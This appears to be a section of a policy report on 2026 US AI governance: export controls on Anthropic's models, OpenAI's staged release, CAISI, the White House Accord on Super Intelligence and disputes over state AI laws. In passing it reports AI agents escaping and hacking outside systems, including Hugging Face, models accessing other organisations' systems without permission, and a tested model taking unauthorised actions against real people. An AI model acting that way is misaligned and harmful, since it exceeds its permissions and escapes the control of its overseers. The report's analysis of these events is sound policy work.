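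### OpenAI's staged release and the August framework

OpenAI received a request rather than an order in late June, when the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI 2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the quickest way to a wider release. The administration consented to a broad launch on 8 July.

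Officials soon explicitly linked the two cases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office (the Bureau of Industry and Security), told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary process (S&P Global (2026)).

The administration finished designing that process in early August and presented it to the largest developers at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish the framework. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

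Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log every use and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would share the review.

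The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan 2026) notes that this excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review could hardly reach them anyway. The largest companies have kept cooperating. OpenAI's Sam Altman later called the government's review of the company's Astra model a "productive process", according to the German newsletter AInauten.

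### What the Commerce Department's authority rests on

The government never published the June directive, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, so the provisions Lutnick cited are known. The department's interpretation of those provisions is partly inferred, because no court ever required the department to explain it.

The department usually applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, through a public list of goods, software and technology that need a licence. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick therefore needed another route, and *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two he chose.

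One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company that a specific export needs a licence, because the item might go to military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, is confidential and takes effect immediately, with no public comment. Kessler testified that it also needs no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips to China.

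A third rule covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals.

The argument is much harder to make for a customer who types a question and reads the answer than for an employee who can copy a model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. The customer never sees the weights or the source code, and the department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also taken the position that using software remotely is not an export. The House evidently saw a gap in the law too, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access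 Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access.

The department would probably reply that access to an AI model is different because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it collects. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answers, so the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

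The order's worldwide scope is a separate weakness. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person. A Canadian accountant, for example, poses no obvious risk to American security. The department could correctly answer that hostile intelligence services hide behind accounts in friendly countries, but the same reasoning would justify worldwide controls on almost any online product.

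Courts might not have settled these questions quickly even if someone had pursued them. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the statute, but that is harder to prove. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the act. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A later commerce secretary could therefore send the same letter to another developer, which would have only hours to decide whether to obey or risk prosecution.

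### Two other statutes, and the Supreme Court

People who want the president to regulate AI without Congress often propose two older laws.

| Statute | What it allows | Main limits | Closest it comes to domestic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Licences for exports of goods, software and technology | Something must go abroad or to a foreign national | Keeping foreign staff away from a model's weights |
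| Defense Production Act (1950) | Priority for defence orders, allocation of scarce resources, demands for information from industry | The purpose must be national defence; most powers expire unless Congress renews them | Requiring reports on training runs |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking or regulating transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad; informational materials are exempt | Cutting a developer off from foreign customers, suppliers or investors |

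Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things. The Pentagon threatened to use it that way in February 2026 to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on military use. The act also lets the government demand information, which is more useful for oversight. Biden used that power in a 2023 order that required reports on training runs using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Trump later revoked the order.

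A president might go further and use the allocation power to take chips away from a large training run. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Those findings could justify moving chips to a military project, but they would not easily justify an order to leave the chips idle.

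The emergency powers act is better suited to controlling foreign access to models. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The act also gives the president little power over an American company training a model in the United States. Many AI companies have foreign shareholders, so a lawyer might claim a foreign interest in everything they own, but a court probably wouldn't accept that as a reason to regulate their research.

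The Supreme Court gave a strong signal about such arguments in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act does not let the president impose tariffs, although it allows him to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts and two other conservatives relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to authorize clearly any executive power of vast economic and political significance. The three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The Court had used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

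These rulings leave some legal support for the Anthropic directive. The emergency act plainly allows the president to block transactions with foreigners, and the tariff ruling did not change that. Judges also tend to defer to presidents on national security, and the dissenters in the tariff case thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A cap on domestic training would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The president would be taking control of one of the country's largest industries based on general words in statutes written before it existed, and neither group of justices in the tariff majority seems likely to accept that.

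### Why control over release does not reach training

A developer that trains a model in Texas, with a staff of citizens and permanent residents, exports nothing. Lutnick's letter mentioned "in-country" transfers, but in the regulations that phrase means a transfer within a foreign country. Export controls can make training harder by separating foreign researchers from their work, and Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude the people needed to fix a dangerous model. But the company could still train a model of any size with its remaining staff.

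Controls on release also come too late for some risks, because the model already exists by the time a developer is ready to launch it. The developer's staff may be using it to build the next model, and a thief could copy the weights. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's AI agents escaped and carried out hacks, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. The August framework comes closest to dealing with this by limiting employees' access during the review, but for no more than 30 days and only if the developer agrees to take part.

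Another export directive may not cut off access worldwide as the June directive did. Americans lost access to the models in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship. If developers can identify foreign users, a similar directive would cut them off but leave the model available to Americans, which would do little to contain a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

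### CAISI's part

CAISI is the civilian body best placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it tests models only with their developers' consent, so it had no formal power over the outcome in June. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. After the alarm over Mythos, it added agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI and announced that it would test versions of models with the safeguards removed, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*.

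Its resources and leadership have been unsteady. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its first year, while Kessler's bureau asked in 2026 for $301 million for export enforcement alone. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. Collin Burns was appointed in April 2026 and served for four days. Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, giving it its present name.

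In the July hearing, Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive that The Wall Street Journal had reported. He also said that judging the risks of models was CAISI's job, not his bureau's. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is unclear whose technical assessment supported the directive.

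The June order did not strengthen CAISI's position. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build the review process and to consult the commerce secretary through CAISI's parent institute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, objects that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that the public can question. The case for the NSA is that it knows more about cyberattacks and can compare a model's abilities with classified ones. Those advantages would matter much less for judging biological risks or a loss of human control.

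### Whether this is licensing

Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that the voluntary framework is "'voluntary' in name only". He writes that no developer can safely refuse a request after what happened to Anthropic. He worries that a president could secretly use this power to favour a company in which his family had invested, or to give his own party early access to a model before an election. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than Biden's rules.

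The security case for acting is stronger than some critics allow. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with some safeguards off, and the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. An official who believes that safeguards have failed cannot wait months for a new regulation, and Congress had provided no better tool than export law. Conner concedes that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

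It is more doubtful that this particular jailbreak justified an emergency order. The government's motives are also open to question, because it was already fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use its models without limits. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation as unconstitutional, writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Her ruling did not concern export controls, but a developer that receives a similar letter could try using it to challenge the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive is some evidence that the government was not acting only out of hostility to Anthropic.

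"Licensing" fairly describes how the largest developers behave, since OpenAI waited for approval before its launch, but the arrangement protects them less than a licence would. Under a licensing system, a company knows the standard it has to meet, can usually appeal a refusal, and can rely on an approval. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release and still lost the model three days after launching it. The company has asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe models under clear procedures, and bills now in Congress would create versions of one. Without such a law, the government's control over releases depends on companies' fear of another letter, and the next president could end the practice without repealing anything.

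### What foreign governments can rely on

Allies received no exemption in June. The day before Trump signed his order, the European Commission confirmed that it had an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Eleven days later the directive barred Anthropic from giving its new models to anyone abroad without a licence. As written, the ban would have covered the British officials who had just helped to test Fable 5. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read this as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, and nothing in the public record suggests that they were the target. But the practical effect on a hospital or ministry that had built its systems on Fable 5 was the same whatever the motive.

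William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export controls, describes the longer-term risk of tight controls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. When Washington restricted night-vision equipment and commercial satellites too tightly, foreign buyers turned to other suppliers or developed their own. He thinks loose controls are risky too, because widely sold technology tends to reach China and Russia. AI customers already have an alternative, since they can download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off.

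Control over access could also help an American president in negotiations, because other governments want the models. A president could offer early access to countries that adopt shared safety rules, and existing export law would probably allow it. But that offer is less valuable since the June order. The August framework leaves it unclear whether a foreign government can be a "trusted partner", and any promise of continued access would be a political commitment that a commerce secretary could override with a letter. Congress could make such a promise more dependable by limiting when the Commerce Department may cut off an ally, but it has not done so.

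## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of safety promises. The accord was broader and much gentler than the June export controls, which applied to one company and two models. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. An AI bill stalled in the Senate on the same day.

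*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories. Chief executives signed for Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which he then ran. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, but both names refer to the same signatory because SpaceX owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

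"Super Intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump made the term official that day with an executive order directing federal agencies to use it in correspondence, websites and reports. He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *What's In A Name?* that the order doesn't change the legal definition of AI, but Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law. Researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. If another government proposed a ban on superintelligence, American officials would first have to ask which meaning it intended.

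### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend), both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
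2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The phrase about hacking is a response to the events of the summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that similar incidents had occurred during testing.

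The accord is most ambitious in applying to training, a stage that neither the June order nor export law covers. A company that kept its promise would look for dangerous abilities while training a model, but it would not have to tell anyone outside the company what it found.

The audits are limited because they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with a weak test for biological risks could pass its audit by running that test correctly. The accord lets the companies decide how good the controls must be, and they agreed to meet regularly to write standards.

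Public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But after the Enron fraud, Congress gave that system legal force through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act limited what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, created a body to inspect audit firms, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has no comparable provisions, contains no penalties and names no enforcer. If a board committee learns that a model is dangerous, it is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company has not promised to delay the release until it does, and the accord gives no official the power to require a delay.

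The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them. This does not commit them to support any particular bill, but it may help a bill's sponsor a little, because Trump and six of the companies most affected have accepted the idea of a law in writing.

A company that ignored its promises might also face legal trouble under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, a risk that grew for Anthropic when it went public in November. But either kind of case would need a promise precise enough to break, and the accord has few. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal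 with misuse of AI. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

### The task force sets dates

The accord contained no deadlines. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, became responsible for setting them. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and so knows the corporate audit system well. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use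 applications, and on the control and accountability of models.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company should do | By | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How strict the controls must be |
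| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Whether all six will use the same minimum |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Its size and its power over a release |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it ends |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

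These dates make it possible to check whether a company has acted, which the September text did not. But they mostly concern setup, and a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined a model. The wording for the last layer is even weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force's 120 days will probably run out before any auditor has reported.

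### Who chooses the auditors and who sees their findings

TechSpot observed in September that the companies appear free to choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the results. The accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditors' reports, so the White House, which arranged the accord, may never see the findings unless a company shares them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. It could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications and disclosure of business ties, and she wants assessors to report what they did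 not examine. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her complaint is easy to check against the accord's text and seems right.

The market may supply some of the missing standards. Desai points to a new service that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, offered by the American accountants' institute and a certification company. But the service was designed for businesses buying AI agents, and judging whether a model in training could help someone build a weapon takes different expertise.

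### Why its backers prefer it to a law

Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. If the companies meet their deadlines, each will have a safety team and an outside auditor about three months after signing. Congress took eighteen months just to pass the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". The accord did not require votes, new legal authority or an agreement with China.

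The accord also has the consent of the companies that must carry it out, including fierce competitors. Huang said the developers were "moving together as one", and Zuckerberg called the accord a start and not the only thing they would ever do. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump gave a more practical reason, saying that frontier models are so complex that outsiders find it hard "to come out and get into" them. That fairly describes the government's lack of expertise, but it also casts some doubt on the accord's outside auditors.

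The signatories disagree about what they have achieved. David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, who wants a law that would slow frontier development, called it only "a start". But he told reporters that by working with the president "we can win safely" (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

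### Why critics doubt it

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what the accord's second layer requires, but they lacked the power to make executives listen. A board committee might help by giving such employees someone above the executives to report to, but only if the directors were willing to delay a profitable product.

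Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Of these, the accord does the least to change the race. A company that spends an extra month fixing a model still loses that month to its competitors, and it cannot be sure they would do the same because it will not see their audits. A law could at least impose the same delay on all developers.

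AI companies already face growing liability without new legislation. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits give companies a reason to take their controls seriously. They could also make audits less candid, because plaintiffs might later use a frank report on a model's dangers against the company.

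### The promises of July 2023

The Biden administration had tried voluntary commitments three years earlier. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to let outside experts test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do safely. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments.

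The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by adding a recurring outside audit, making directors responsible, and setting dates. But it drops the promise to publish, which had let outsiders check on the companies.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its eight promises. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The difference hardly matters to another government deciding whether to rely on American promises, since it cannot give credit for precautions it doesn't know about.

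In a one-year check in 2024, MIT Technology Review found more testing and more work on watermarks for AI-generated content, but could not tell whether the companies would have done these things anyway. The same doubt will apply to the accord, because most signatories already had safety teams and some already paid outside evaluators.

### What another government could build on

The accord is an agreement between a president and six companies. No other country is a party to it, so none can complain to Washington if a company breaks it. It ranks below even the political commitments the United States has made to China, which are at least promises between governments.

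Voluntary promises can spread across borders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. Five of the accord's six signatories were among the sixteen. On paper, those five promised more in Seoul than they did at the White House two years later, which is some evidence against the hope that voluntary commitments grow stricter over time.

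The best opportunity is probably the call for independent safety checks in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. Trump could endorse that call without asking the companies for anything new, and might present it as the rest of the world adopting his accord. Other G20 governments could then ask their own developers to hire auditors and agree on what an audit should cover.

An arrangement with China to limit AI would need much more than the accord provides. Beijing would want evidence that American developers were complying, and unpublished reports by auditors the developers chose would not persuade it. The companies could share audit results with foreign governments, but they would be reluctant to reveal their models' weaknesses to a rival power, and Washington might well forbid it. Above all, the accord does not limit anything the two governments could measure, such as the size of a training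 run.

A future president could let the accord lapse by no longer asking about it. The companies said they would carry out the controls regardless, but a new chief executive or a hard year could change that, and no rule covers a developer that never signed. The internal teams and outside auditors would be more likely to survive if Congress required them. An existing law helped the Kigali Amendment pass the Senate. If the six companies were already paying for audits, that practice might similarly help a law requiring them. A cap on training would get no such help, because the accord would not have reduced the burden of a cap on the companies.

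## The dispute over state AI laws

Congress has not turned any of the accord's promises into law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address many of the same issues. All three laws require the largest frontier developers to write and publish safety plans, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. These are the main binding American rules written for such companies, so a foreign government that wants to know what US law already requires of them has to look to the states. The Trump administration is trying to override these state laws.

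The dispute has also held up federal legislation. The sponsors of any AI bill have to decide whether it will override state law, which is called preemption. Many Republicans and AI companies want a federal law mainly because it could preempt state laws. Many Democrats reject preemption unless the federal law protects people at least as well as the state laws it replaces. A statute to implement an international agreement would probably face the same disagreement, because it would regulate the same companies.

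### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires such a "kill switch".

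SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

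Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework breaks the law, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. This makes SB 53 stronger than the White House accord, which has no penalties and does not require companies to publish anything. But each company still decides what to promise in its framework. The penalties are also small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. Repeated violations could cost more, because the limit applies to each one.

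Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after getting legislators to agree to amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to SB 53, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points to additions on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight.

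| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same |
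| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Who oversees it | The emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly more for repeat violations |

The last entry is uncertain because summaries of the New York act give different maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a limit of $1 million per violation, but the agreement Hochul announced in December allowed up to $3 million for violations after the first.

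New York has done more than California to set up an office that can carry out its AI law. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees that fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. CAISI, the federal testing body, has no comparable income and cannot write rules.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent outside audit of developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction does so. Legislators in California and New York had considered outside reviews but dropped them.

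None of the three laws caps the size of a training run, so they would do little to help the United States comply with an agreement that set such a cap. They would be more useful for an agreement on transparency. CSIS found the same four duties in the state laws, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024: write a safety plan, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. The European rules still cover more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do. An international agreement limited to the four shared duties would require little new from the largest American AI companies. Refrigerant makers were in the same position when the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment.

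### Attempts at preemption in Congress

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, which needed only 51 votes in the Senate. To fit the limits on such bills, they tied a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to federal grants for broadband. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the plan used $500 million of new money to put conditions on a $42.45 billion programme. She argued that the government could cancel grants it had already promised and reissue them with the moratorium attached. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, disputed that reading.

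The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption in general. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed. In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft federal AI law that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, largely matched the White House's priorities. The vote is better evidence that senators did not want to suspend state laws for ten years with nothing to replace them.

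In November 2025, Republican legislators were again seeking support for preempting state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out. President Trump then turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December.

The order also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, and the White House published one on 20 March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of non-binding recommendations. In the four-page document, the White House asks Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" (eWeek, *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). Alston & Bird notes that these include laws regulating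 AI development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be among them.

*White House doubles down on AI bill* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded that the bill would have to be bipartisan. Democrats wanted privacy, transparency, consumer redress and a serious role for states, and found none of these in the framework. *Tech* (2026), an analysis on the website of Representative Ted Lieu, who was helping to write the Democrats' own plan, reports that he preferred to negotiate after the midterm elections, when his party might have more leverage. Democrats will gain that leverage in January, when they take control of the House. A bipartisan House draft in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but its Democratic co-author now wants stricter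 state laws to survive.

### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders, which are the president's instructions to federal agencies. An agency can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given it power over the subject. As JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains, state AI laws therefore remain in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

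Trump's lawyers evidently understood this. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cancels no state law and instead tells agencies to look for existing powers they can use:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and had to make the states on it ineligible for some broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".
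- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Each of these measures has legal weaknesses. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms affected were in other states. Grant conditions need a basis in the statute, and Congress set up the broadband programme to provide internet access. An FTC policy statement would only give the agency's opinion of the law. The communications commission's standard would threaten SB 53 most directly, since both concern disclosure,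 but no statute clearly gives the commission power over AI models. The deadline for that standard also does not start until the Commerce Department publishes its list.

### What the lawsuits and funding threats have achieved

The Justice Department entered its first case on 24 April 2026, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado's law, due to take effect in June, was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some discrimination intended to promote diversity.

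No judge ruled on that claim. The company, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notifying people. The FTC published its draft policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the statement's main example was the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed.

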